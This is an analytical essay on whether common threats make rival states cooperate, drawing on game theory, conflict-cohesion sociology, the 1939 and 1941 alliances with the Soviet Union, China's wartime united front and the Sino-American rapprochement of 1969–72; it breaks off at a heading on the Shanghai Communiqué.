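# Whether Shared External Threats Make Rival States Cooperate

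## The claim that a common threat unites rival states

Many people expect two hostile states to set aside their quarrel when something more dangerous than either of them threatens both. The proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" expresses this idea, and people return to it whenever a new danger appears. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that an attack from another planet would quickly make the world forget its differences, and some writers on artificial intelligence now hope that AI systems beyond human control would unite the United States and China. Some rivals have cooperated against a shared danger and others have kept quarrelling, so the useful question is under what conditions a common threat leads rivals to cooperate.

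### Rivals without a referee

Two states are rivals when they regard each other as a lasting military or political threat and compete over several issues for years. India and Pakistan are rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union were for more than four decades. A single border incident or a hard-fought trade deal between friendly states does not make a rivalry. The length of the quarrel matters because officials on each side judge every new proposal by earlier ones.

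No world government stands above rival states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean disorder. Two firms that distrust each other can sign a contract and go to court over it, but no police force will make a state keep a treaty. A state that disarms while its rival cheats may not discover its mistake until there is a war. To trust a rival, states therefore need inspectors and satellites, and forces held back in case the other side is lying.

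Repeated dealings can partly substitute for a court. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes how they let states enforce a bargain themselves by threatening to answer cheating in kind. For example, each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone on the understanding that attacking them would bring an attack on its own. This works only if both governments care enough about the future and expect to go on dealing with each other. It works worst where one betrayal could be fatal, since a state that has lost the war cannot retaliate.

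### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. The danger threatens both states.
2. Both governments recognise it.
3. Both rank it above their rivalry.
4. Acting together reduces it more than acting alone.
5. Neither expects the other to exploit the cooperation.

Therefore the two rivals will cooperate against it.

A simple game shows what each premise contributes. Each state can cooperate or refuse, and the outcomes have made-up values, where higher is better. D is the harm that a common danger would do to each state. We assume for now that only joint action can remove the danger.

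| What happens | Value to a state, no common danger | Value with a common danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| The rival cooperates, this state refuses | 4 | 4 − D |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 − D |
| This state cooperates, the rival refuses | 0 | 0 − D |

Without the danger, a state does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival refuses. Two prudent governments therefore both refuse and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game researchers have used most to explain why cooperation between states is hard.

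When the danger is added and D is larger than 1, refusing a cooperative rival yields less than 3, so a state no longer gains by cheating. But a state that cooperates alone still does worse than one that refuses alongside its rival. Mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do. Games in which the players mainly have to settle on the same choice are called coordination games. According to Fearon, realist scholars, who stress power and insecurity, had already classed allying against a common threat as a coordination game.

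The table also shows how much trust cooperation requires. If a government thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating beats refusing by D × p − 1, so it should cooperate when p is greater than 1/D. When D is 2, it must think the rival more likely than not to cooperate, but when D is 10, any probability above one in ten is enough. The proverb is therefore partly right, because two rivals need less trust to cooperate when the danger is worse.

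The argument fails if one state would lose 10 from the danger and the other only 0.5. The second state still does better by cheating (3.5 against 3), and the first can work that out. The result is the same if both would lose 10 but one government sees only a one-in-twenty chance that the danger is real, because that government will act as if D were 0.5. Both governments may also fully recognise the danger and still rank it below the rivalry. If the advantage from cheating were worth 20 instead of 1, a danger of 10 would not change either government's decision.

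The outcome also depends on how the states' efforts affect the danger. If cooperation does nothing to reduce it, both states suffer D in every row and the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one state's effort is enough to protect both, each would prefer that the other make it, and they may both wait until it is too late. Even if every other premise holds, both governments may still refuse to cooperate because each expects the other to take advantage.

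Fearon thinks, with some reason, that two-by-two games of this sort are bad models of what leaders face, because there is never just one way to cooperate. A treaty can divide the burden in different ways, and the parties have to agree on which treaty to have before anyone can enforce it. Both may prefer several possible agreements to none but rank them differently, and each has reason to bluff about the least it would accept. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under them. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes holding out for better terms more worthwhile, since the state that wins them will enjoy them for longer.

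So even if all five premises hold, agreement can still come late, while the two sides argue over who pays and who inspects whom. The delay is probably longer for dangers that grow over decades than for an army at the border, and longer still when one state can safely wait longer than the other.

### Threats and enemies

A common threat is a danger that could seriously harm both rivals, whatever its source. A common enemy is a common threat that is an actor with its own aims, such as a hostile third state. Nazi Germany was a common enemy of the United States and the Soviet Union. A new strain of influenza would be a common threat to both countries, but not a common enemy.

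Facing a common enemy, rather than a danger such as a virus, can both help and hinder cooperation. Governments can count an enemy's divisions, plan a joint campaign against it, denounce it and recognise its defeat. A virus gives generals and politicians no such target, and its defeat may be hard to date. But governments can also try to deter an enemy or make terms with it, and an enemy can endanger the partnership it provoked by offering one partner a separate peace, which a virus cannot do. The proverb is about enemies, and much of people's confidence in it comes from wars, so applying it to other kinds of danger requires separate evidence.

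### What "uniting" can mean

People use the word "unite" for three different results. The first is limited cooperation, in which states agree on measures to address a single danger but remain rivals. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks to cap some of their nuclear missiles, but they kept competing almost everywhere else. The second is alignment, in which states coordinate policy against a third party, with or without a formal alliance, as Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did when they fought Germany together from 1941. The third and most demanding is rivalry termination, in which the two sides settle their main disputes and stop threatening each other militarily, as France and West Germany did after the Second World War.

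Evidence for one of these outcomes is poor evidence for another. States in an alignment may work together far more closely than under any arms treaty, and the alignment may still dissolve as soon as the common enemy is beaten. The five premises support limited cooperation at most, or alignment where the danger is an enemy. They do not cover the disputes over territory, ideology or status that made the states rivals. The claim that a common threat will end a rivalry therefore needs a further premise, for instance that habits of working together will outlast the danger.

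### Simmel, Coser and the unity of groups

The scholarly form of the idea began in sociology as a claim about relations within groups. Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), argued that a group at war has to concentrate its energies, as a fighter does. In peacetime its members can avoid clashing by going their own ways, but conflict forces them together, so they must either tolerate one another or part. In his example, a moment of danger either unites a family with strong but hidden differences for a long time or divides it permanently. Two years later, in *Folkways*, the sociologist William Graham Sumner kept only the unifying effect: "The exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside."

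The American sociologist Lewis Coser made the idea a standard proposition of social science with *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), which grew out of his doctoral work on Simmel's chapter on conflict. Coser argued that groups in continued struggle with outsiders tolerate only limited disagreement, and that when disagreement goes further, the group either splits or expels the dissenters. He added that conflict with some parties produces coalitions with others, even between former antagonists.

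That last remark bears on rival states, and Simmel developed it further. He thought that struggle showed its unifying power most strongly when it drew competitors or enemies together. He wrote that even the bitterest enmity does not prevent a coalition against a common enemy. In eighteenth-century Britain, the most radical Whigs, who found the Whig minister Robert Walpole insufficiently Whiggish, joined their Tory opponents to bring him down. But Simmel expected little of such unions once their purpose was gone. The more the partners differ, the fewer interests they share, until only self-preservation remains. The Greek cities went back to their separate lives when the Persian danger had passed. Where unity did last, as among the Swiss after their struggle against Austria, he believed that the fighting had activated a latent bond between the parties.

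He also thought that a standing threat was better than an actual war at holding together partners who were at odds in some way. He cited the Achaean League, an alliance of ancient Greek cities whose many enemies were for the time being busy elsewhere. Yet hostility to what he called an "abstract enemy", such as workers' hostility to employers as a class, could give people a lasting sense of belonging together without leading them to act as a group.

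Later research made the prior bond a formal condition. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed work from four disciplines and found that outside conflict increases cohesion only under certain conditions. As Davis, Lamoreaux and Miles summarise them in *Application of the Conflict-Cohesion Hypothesis to Nation-States*, these include a threat that affects all members equally and that they can do something about. The group must also have existed before the threat, with some cohesion and with leaders able to enforce more of it. Two rival states can meet the conditions about the threat, but they have no common leadership and can hardly be called a group.

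An economic version of the argument relies less on fellow feeling. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) models players who divide their resources between production, fighting other groups and fighting within their own. Using more resources against outsiders leaves fewer for fighting each other. Rival states face the same trade-off when a third power forces them to move troops away from their shared border. However, the model takes the groups as given, while governments are often trying to decide which side a rival belongs on.

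An external threat does not reliably unite people even within one country. Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) looked for this effect in American politics in three ways. Speeches in Congress about a foreign adversary used to be less partisan during a crisis with that country, but this is no longer true, and many recent crises coincided with more division. Crises only briefly narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president. Finally, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about threats from China and disliked the opposing party no less afterwards. Reports from nonpartisan experts brought their views of China closer together, but the same information pushed those views further apart when it came with a cue from a partisan politician.

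A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, also found no measurable change in hostility between the parties, and it casts doubt on the fear that outside threats make the hostility worse. Davis and colleagues had expected international war to raise cohesion but found no significant link in some 150,000 survey responses from around the world, though they measured cohesion with a single question. Reading a report about China is very different from being invaded, so these findings don't rule out a strong effect from a danger on the scale of 1941, but they do mean that the effect can't be assumed.

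Desch (1996), in *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, argued that the world wars and the Cold War increased the cohesion of the states that went through them. If so, each rival already helps to hold the other together by being its outside enemy. To unite them, a new danger has to displace a threat around which both countries have built armies, careers and party platforms.

### Four ways in which threats differ

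Dangers that look equally grave can put very different strains on the five premises, and four properties account for much of the difference.

The clearest difference among shared threats is that an enemy, unlike an epidemic or a drought, can choose to respond to what the partners do, court one of them, or back down.

The origin of a threat also matters. An exogenous threat is one whose likelihood does not depend on how the rivals compete with each other; an asteroid on course for the Earth would be a pure example. An endogenous threat, such as a nuclear war between them, is one that their competition creates or enlarges. To reduce an endogenous threat, each state has to give up some of what it is doing to get ahead of the other, so it sacrifices more by cooperating and fears being cheated more.

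A common threat can hurt one rival sooner or more than the other, as rising seas threaten a low-lying country before a mountainous one. The less exposed state may demand payment for its help or quietly welcome its rival's trouble.

Finally, governments may not agree that the danger exists. A threat is disputed when people within or across the rival states disagree about its existence, size or timing. Once an army has invaded, the threat is no longer in dispute. But when a danger may be years away or may never come, a government has to decide whether to believe in it while its rival has reason to exaggerate it or play it down.

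## Wartime alliances between ideological enemies

The best evidence that a shared threat can make enemies cooperate is the alliance that Britain and the United States made with the Soviet Union in 1941. Soviet leaders had spent two decades calling for the overthrow of capitalism, yet their country fought Germany alongside Britain for almost four years and alongside the United States for more than three. In August 1939, however, when Hitler was already threatening Poland, the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany. An explanation of why enemies join forces has to account for both the pact and the later alliance.

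### Balancing against the greater danger

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped much of the later debate, thought that alliances follow from anarchy, in which states care first about keeping their position. He concluded that states prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions (quoted in Schweller, *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). He called joining the weaker side balancing and joining the stronger side bandwagoning.

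Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, agreed that states usually balance, but argued that they balance against threats rather than against power alone. The threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power (its total resources), how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive other governments believe its intentions to be. Walt's 1985 article *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* had explained that balancing is safer because a state that joins the dominant power has to trust that power to remain benevolent, while partners who cannot easily dominate it require less trust.

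In June 1941, the Soviet Union had about twice Germany's population and an ideology openly hostile to Britain's. But German forces were just across the Channel. Their bombers had killed more than 40,000 British civilians since the previous September, and Hitler had conquered most of western Europe. Germany was plainly the greater threat to Britain in proximity, offensive capability and intentions. Walt's version also explains the size of the winning coalition better than Waltz's does. By 1944 the Allies were much stronger, and a state that simply joined the weaker side would have switched to Germany's.

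Walt found ideology to be a weaker motive for alliance than balancing. Some ideologies even divide the states that share them, as communism did when China and the Soviet Union fell out. His theory therefore predicts that ideological enemies will ally when a third state threatens both of them more than they threaten each other.

### What the allies shared and withheld

Winston Churchill had wanted to crush the Bolshevik government in 1919, but on 22 June 1941, within hours of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, he promised the Soviets all the help Britain could give. In July the two governments agreed to aid each other and to make no separate peace, and the following May they signed a twenty-year treaty. The United States extended Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union in November 1941, a month before entering the war. The programme supplied countries fighting Germany and its partners without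 requiring immediate payment.

The United States provided about $50 billion in Lend-Lease aid worldwide, including about $11 billion to the Soviet Union. The Soviet shipments included some 400,000 trucks and jeeps, 14,000 aircraft and more than 4 million tons of food. Most of this arrived after the Soviet victory at Stalingrad, so it probably did more to speed the Red Army's advance than to prevent its collapse. The United States was equipping the army of a state it had refused to recognise until 1933.

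Public feeling in Britain changed as well. An essay in the American quarterly VQR describes widespread enthusiasm for Russia. The hammer and sickle became a popular emblem, and organisers held "Tanks-for-Russia Weeks" to speed up production. Britain sent equipment at some risk to its own defences. According to the essay, nothing suggested that Russians felt a similar enthusiasm for Britain.

The governments were more guarded about anything that would still matter after the war. Britain and the United States built the atomic bomb together, and at Quebec in August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would tell a third party about it without the other's consent. The physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged them to tell Moscow about the project before the bomb was ready. They refused, and decided to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. In July 1945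 President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew more than this from spies who had been reporting on the project for years.

The worst quarrel was over the second front, a landing in France that would draw German divisions away from the east. In June 1942 the Allies issued a communiqué declaring full understanding about the urgent task of creating one that year, although the British privately told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that they could make no promise. In August Churchill went to Moscow to tell Stalin that there would be no landing in France that year. The Western allies landed in North Africa instead, and then in Italy. When they put off the French landing again in 1943, Stalin sent an angry protest and recalled his ambassadors from London and Washington.

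Churchill feared a failed landing and had too few ships and landing craft, but Stalin could easily suspect him of wanting the Germans and Soviets to wear each other down. Two days after the German invasion, the *New York Times* had reported that Truman, then a senator, proposed helping whichever side was losing so that the two would kill as many of each other as possible. All three governments preferred the alliance to a German victory but disagreed about whose soldiers would die for it, which is the kind of dispute over terms that Fearon describes. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the war, while Britain and the United States together lost fewer than a million.

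Still, the alliance held. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that they would not make a separate peace. At Tehran that November they committed to landing in France the following spring, and Stalin promised an offensive to coincide with the landing. Both sides broadly kept their word in June 1944.

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the partnership broke down quickly. Within days Truman cut Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union, though he restored some of them after protests. That same month Churchill's military planners completed a study he had requested of a surprise attack on Soviet forces in Europe, with German troops fighting on the Western side. They thought its prospects poor, and the plan was dropped. The disputes over Poland and Germany that the allies had managed during the war soon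 dominated their relations. By April 1949 the United States and Britain had formed NATO, an alliance against the Soviet Union, and in 1955 Moscow annulled the twenty-year treaty it had signed with Britain in 1942.

### The same enemy in 1939

Stalin had proposed an alliance with Britain and France before the war. In March 1939 Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands, and Britain promised to defend Poland. In April the Soviet government suggested that the three powers promise to defend one another and the states between Germany and the Soviet Union. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had just confessed in a private letter to "the most profound distrust of Russia". He doubted that the Red Army could mount an effective offensive, which was reasonable after Stalin's purge of its officers. His government accepted the idea of a three-power pact only in late May.

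The negotiators then spent weeks on how to define indirect aggression, such as a coup in a Baltic state that brought a pro-German government to power. A broad definition might have given Moscow an excuse to occupy its neighbours. Britain and France finally sent officers to discuss military plans, but they travelled by slow passenger ship, and the head of the British mission arrived without written authority to agree to anything. On 14 August the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, asked whether Soviet troops could cross Poland and Romania to reach the Germans. Poland refused because it expected the troops to stay.

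On 23 August Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, flew to Moscow and signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between the two powers. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and the Soviet Union followed on the 17th. For most of the next two years Soviet oil, grain and metals helped Germany fight Britain.

All five premises of the argument looked achievable in the summer of 1939. Germany threatened Britain, France and the Soviet Union, their governments knew it, and a joint war on two fronts was the best way to stop it. But Hitler could try to win over one of the partners. He offered Stalin peace for the moment and a large share of Poland, while Britain and France could offer only a probable war, in which Stalin suspected they would leave most of the fighting to him.

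Scholars still disagree about how to classify Stalin's choice. Schweller points out that it could count either as bandwagoning, to divert a German attack elsewhere, or as buck-passing, which means leaving other states to stop an aggressor. More broadly, he criticizes Walt for studying only states under threat, and so missing those that choose allies "by appetite as well as fear". A dissatisfied state may side with a powerful aggressor to gain something, as Italy did when it attacked France in 1940. The pact offered Stalin both safety and territory, so it is hard to say which mattered more to him.

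The political scientist Robert Kaufman considered the 1930s an easy test for Walt's theory, because Hitler was so clearly a danger, and concluded that the theory had failed it. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this reply convincing, and it explains why Britain and France were slow to act. But the Moscow talks failed in August 1939, when Hitler's intentions were no longer in much doubt. By then Britain and France were balancing against Germany, but they couldn't agree on terms with the Soviet Union, the rival whose army they most needed.

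### When ideology blocks an alliance

Domestic politics is part of the explanation. Narizny, in *The Political Economy of Alignment*, finds that British parties consistently took opposing positions on alignment with the European great powers before both world wars. He attributes this to the economic interests behind each party. Whatever the cause, the disagreement shows that parties in the same country could face the same threat and reach opposite conclusions about allies.

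In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) gives ideology a larger role than Walt does. Haas argues that a shared military threat pushes ideological enemies together while their differences pull them apart. One of two conditions that help decide which force is stronger is regime vulnerability, meaning how easily a country's political system could undergo major ideological change. Leaders who fear revolution at home have reason to avoid an ally whose friendship would make local revolutionaries respectable.

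The other condition is ideological distance. A government finds it easier to join an ideological enemy against a state whose ideology it dislikes at least as much. Haas applies this to present-day Asia in an essay that Drezner quotes. He writes that, if the Cold War is any guide, illiberal leaders are much more likely to align with the United States when they believe they are ideologically closer to it than to China.

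In *Frenemies*, Haas uses the failure of Britain and France to ally with the Soviet Union between 1933 and 1939 as his main example of an alliance that never formed. Many French and British conservatives thought communism at least as dangerous as Nazism. In France, the Communists won about 15 per cent of the vote in 1936, and a wave of strikes and factory occupations followed. The French government had signed a mutual assistance treaty with Moscow in 1935 but never added the military agreement needed to make it effective. By contrast, Churchill's coalition of 1941 included the Labour Party and had little to fear from Britain's small Communist Party. Stalin helped ease such fears in 1943 by dissolving the Communist International, through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties.

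Haas's account explains why leaders in the same country disagreed, which German military strength alone does not. Hostility to communism was not decisive in itself, since Churchill detested communism as much as Chamberlain did but still called for a Soviet alliance in 1939 because he thought Germany was the greater danger. Doubts about the Red Army and Poland's refusal to admit it were also obstacles, and even a braver government in Paris or London could not have removed them by itself. Ideological fears probably did the most harm by delaying an offer to Stalin, which might have reached him before Hitler's if it had been made in April.

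### Nationalists and Communists in China

China's civil war involved the same struggle over priorities, but between parties rather than states. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and Mao Zedong's Communists each held territory and commanded an army. They had been at war since 1927, when Chiang turned on his Communist partners and had thousands of them killed. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Chiang kept to a policy of pacifying the country before resisting Japan. In December 1936, two of his own generals kidnapped him at Xi'an to make him stop fighting the Communists and fight Japan instead.

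Full-scale war with Japan began in July 1937, and by September the Nationalists and Communists had announced a united front. The Communists put their troops under nominal Nationalist command as the Eighth Route Army and, a little later, the New Fourth Army. In practice they kept control of both and used the war to organise the countryside behind Japanese lines. The Nationalists responded by stationing hundreds of thousands of troops around the main Communist base in the north-west instead of using them against the Japanese.

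In late 1940 Chiang ordered the Communist New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze. In January 1941 a much larger Nationalist force surrounded its headquarters column of about 9,000 troops in southern Anhui and killed or captured most of them. Chiang then declared the army dissolved, and the Communists promptly rebuilt it. Neither party formally ended the united front, since neither wanted to be blamed for dividing the country while Japan occupied much of it. After Japan's surrender they negotiated briefly and returned to civil war, which the Communists won in 1949.

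By the time of the ambush, the Japanese advance had slowed and the front had largely settled, which left both parties freer to prepare for war with each other. China's alliance was therefore breaking down more than four years before Japan was defeated, even though its army was still deep inside the country.

### Whether distrust weakens a war effort

*External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) uses a mathematical model to argue that mutual suspicion can make an alliance of enemies stronger. The model has three players, two of them allied against the third. Each divides its resources between production and arms. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and victorious allies split the loser's unspent resources in proportion to the arms each contributed. Arms therefore protect both allies, but they also earn their owner a larger share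 of the spoils.

The model then adds a probability, v, that the allies will end up fighting each other. If they do, all three players fight alone. Players use the same arms against outsiders and against their ally, unlike in Münster and Staal's model. A player who fears its ally therefore arms more heavily, and the ally does the same.

If all three players have equal resources, then by the model's formulas, allies who trust each other completely (v = 0) spend about 30 per cent of their resources on arms. Each is tempted to leave the arming to its partner. When they trust each other less (v = 0.5), they spend about 46 per cent. Their combined share of all arms rises from 44 to 56 per cent, and so does their chance of beating the outsider if they stay together. Niou and Zeigler call this the alliance paradox.

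The condition "if they stay together" matters a great deal because, when v is one half, the alliance breaks up half the time. The probability that it survives and wins is then only 28 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the trusting allies. Distrust reduces the outsider's chance of winning, but much of that lost chance goes to one ally fighting alone. The article also proves that some degree of rivalry always raises an ally's expected payoff. With equal resources, however, the largest possible gain under its formulas is little more than one per cent, which seems too small to justify seeking out an untrustworthy partner.

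Rivalry also changes how allies share the burden of defence. Economists since Mancur Olson have expected small allies to free ride on large ones, because the large ally will pay for most of the defence anyway. In one of the article's examples, the stronger ally has 46 per cent of the resources in the system, the weaker has 29 and the enemy has 25. Under the article's formulas, without rivalry, the weaker ally spends about 1 per cent of its resources on arms and the stronger about 37 per cent. The weaker ally still free rides at low levels of rivalry. When v is one half, however, it spends about 45 per cent and the stronger about 35, because the weaker ally would be in great danger if the alliance collapsed.

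This danger also affects the choice of partner. In another example, a player with 30 per cent of the resources can join an equal against a larger third player or side with the larger player. It prefers the equal even when the chance of fighting that partner is twice as high. Niou and Zeigler describe the pattern as bandwagoning with friends and balancing with enemies.

The model leaves out several things that mattered in the wartime cases. It counts every soldier against the common enemy as long as the alliance holds, but Chiang's blockade kept large forces away from the Japanese. It allows no gifts between allies, so it cannot represent Lend-Lease. It also assumes that neither partner joins the third player when an alliance breaks up, although this was a possibility during the Moscow talks in 1939. The article acknowledges this last simplification.

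Some evidence supports the trade-off between strength and stability. Niou and Zeigler cite Zeigler's finding that about three-quarters of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or were ideologically opposed, and that such coalitions made a return to civil war more likely. They also report that allied states entered militarised conflicts with each other 135 times between 1816 and 2001. These figures show that rivals often ally and that allies often fight, but they don't show that distrust made anyone fight harder against the common enemy.

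### Alliances meant to restrain the ally

Some rivals form alliances without a common enemy. The historian Paul Schroeder, whose argument Walt summarises, held that states form alliances to oppose a threat, to accommodate one through a "pact of restraint", or to give great powers a tool for managing weaker states. The political scientist Patricia Weitsman used the term "tethering" for alliances that adversaries form to neutralise the threats they pose to each other. In 1873, for example, Bismarck brought Austria-Hungary and Russia into the Three Emperors' League with Germany, largely to keep Austro-Russian competition in the Balkans from becoming a war.

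Many alliances serve both to counter an outside threat and to control a partner. According to Niou and Zeigler, Egypt allied with Syria in the 1960s against Israel, but also to control Syria, whose belligerence might drag Egypt into war. Scholars who count alliances between rivals as evidence that common threats unite them need to know what each partner feared. If each mainly feared the other, the alliance shows that rivals can sometimes manage their own conflict without a greater outside threat.

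The British-Soviet alliance of 1941 was aimed at Germany and owed a great deal to German decisions. Germany had been dangerous in 1939 too, but Stalin could still make terms with it, and Britain still had France as an ally. By the end of June 1941, France had fallen and Hitler had attacked the Soviet Union, the one great power that was supplying him. Neither Churchill nor Stalin had a better partner left. An immediate threat can make rivals start cooperating within weeks, and they can go on to share weapons and coordinate offensives, as they did in 1944. They are less likely to cooperate in advance, while each can still hope that the enemy will attack someone else. The common war also did not settle the future of Poland, whose invasion had brought Britain into the war. The Red Army occupied the country, and Stalin decided who would govern it.

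## The Sino-American rapprochement of 1971–72

In February 1972 Richard Nixon, who had built his early career on anti-communism, flew to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong. American and Chinese troops had fought each other in Korea two decades earlier, and the United States still recognised the Nationalists on Taiwan as the government of China. But Nixon and Mao shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. Their rapprochement, or return to better relations, is a favourite example for people who expect common threats to unite rivals, including some who hope that AI will be such a threat. Unlike the alliance of 1941, it happened when neither country was at war with the common enemy.

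### The border war of 1969

China and the Soviet Union became allies in 1950, but within a decade they were quarrelling over doctrine, nuclear aid and the leadership of world communism. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China. The quarrel grew more dangerous in August 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a reforming communist government. According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, Mao wondered aloud whether the invasion was the prelude to a general war. In January 1969 he had Chinese newspapers publish Nixon's inaugural address, which hinted at better relations with all countries.

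On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed dozens of them. Soviet forces struck back on 15 March. Burr (2001), a historian who collected declassified American records of the crisis, concludes that the Chinese apparently started the fighting in response to earlier Soviet provocations. If so, Mao helped create the Soviet threat that later led him to seek better relations with the United States.

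After a particularly bloody clash in Xinjiang on 13 August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer with diplomatic cover in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear weapons sites. Burr leaves open whether Moscow was testing reactions to a real plan or trying to frighten Beijing. The State Department treated the question as a curiosity and put the chance of a strike at less than even. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote in the margin of a memo, "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

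American officials disagreed about whether a Soviet attack on China would be bad for the United States. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, advised him that a limited war between the two countries was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might be a "solution" to the problem of China's bomb. In the early 1960s Washington had asked Moscow about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. The China scholar Allen Whiting argued instead that the crisis gave the United States an opening with China, which needed someone to balance the Soviets. Burr thinks Whiting's briefing significantly influenced Kissinger.

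### The marshals' advice

That spring Mao had asked four army marshals, Chen Yi, Ye Jianying, Xu Xiangqian and Nie Rongzhen, to study China's international position. All four had come under attack in the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies within the party. They met six times in June and July, for 19 hours in all. An aide assigned by Premier Zhou Enlai took notes and published excerpts from their work in 1992, so the surviving text is one participant's selection.

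The marshals' July report, *A Preliminary Evaluation of the War Situation* (1969), ranked the Soviet Union as a more serious threat than the United States. Soviet troops were massing on the border, while the Americans were an ocean away and had suffered in Korea and Vietnam. Balance-of-threat theory would predict this ranking. Still, the marshals thought a large war unlikely because, in their view, Moscow cared most about Europe, had only one railway for supplying an army in Siberia, and feared having to fight the United States as well. They suspected that Washington wanted to stand aside while China and the Soviet Union fought each other, and they recommended opposing both superpowers.

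The report also described the Americans and the Soviets as two "brands" of the international bourgeoisie. This was standard abuse, but it also meant that Chinese leaders no longer counted the Soviet Union as a fellow communist state. Ideological distance, in Haas's sense, was therefore less of an obstacle to siding with the United States against the Soviets.

On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made a sudden detour to Beijing to see Zhou and offer talks. Six days later the marshals submitted *Our Views about the Current Situation* (1969). They argued that a Soviet decision to attack depended largely on the American attitude. In their view, the United States would hate to see the Soviet Union win and build an empire with more resources and manpower than its own, and the Soviets already feared that China might ally with the Americans. China could therefore gain some protection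 merely by seeming likely to talk to the United States. The marshals advised accepting, when the time was right, an American proposal to resume ambassadorial talks in Warsaw, and described negotiation as a way of fighting both superpowers.

Chen Yi went further in a separate note, *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations* (1969), which offered what he called "wild" ideas. He wrote that China should propose talks at ministerial level or higher without preconditions, and that the two sides could settle the Taiwan question gradually. He expected the Americans to agree because Nixon wanted China's help against the Soviets.

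None of this reassured Mao and Zhou at first. American public statements had been too vague to show which side Washington favoured, and the two leaders suspected it of supporting Moscow. The Soviets had meanwhile asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), news of these approaches convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was credible. By October they had left the capital and put their small nuclear force on full alert, for the only time in its history. Border talks opened that month, and no attack came. China and the United States did almost nothing together at the most dangerous moment, despite their common enemy, largely because neither could tell what the other would do.

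### Kissinger in Beijing

Reducing that uncertainty took almost two years of hints. The State Department's Office of the Historian dates Nixon's first easing of trade controls to June 1969. That autumn the United States withdrew two destroyers from the Taiwan Strait and presented this to Beijing as a concession, although it had already decided to withdraw them to save money. The Warsaw talks resumed in January 1970. Contacts lapsed when American troops entered Cambodia, and again during fighting in Laos the next year. In April 1971 China invited an American table tennis team, and on 9 July Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing from Pakistan.

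Zhou wanted to discuss Taiwan first. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records his insistence that the United States recognise his government as the only legitimate one in China, accept Taiwan as a Chinese province and withdraw its forces from the island. Kissinger replied that two-thirds of those forces were there to support the war in Indochina and could leave soon after it ended, while the rest could be reduced as relations improved. He promised not to support Taiwanese independence or a "two Chinas" policy, but said formal recognition was impossible in the next year and a half. Zhou agreed that Nixon could visit before recognition, provided the two sides had settled the general direction.

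Kissinger's report to Nixon, *My Talks with Chou En-lai* (1971), shows the Soviet threat less directly. Zhou spoke of the Soviets with contempt and said that China feared no one. Yet he preferred Nixon to meet the Soviet leaders before coming to Beijing, because China was not looking for unnecessary trouble. Kissinger thought this was perhaps the most significant sign of Chinese anxiety. He warned Nixon that the Chinese "do not wish us well," but said they were deeply worried about the Soviet threat and saw the United States as a balancing force.

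Zhou feared other countries too. He repeatedly raised the revival of Japanese militarism and imagined the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan carving up China. Kissinger promised that Washington would never collude with anyone against China, and argued that American troops in Japan helped to restrain the Japanese. Zhou ended by asking him to make sure that Japanese soldiers did not replace the Americans on Taiwan. China therefore wanted the United States, among other things, to restrain its ally Japan, and would have wanted this even without a Soviet army on the Chinese border.

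### The Shanghai Communiqué

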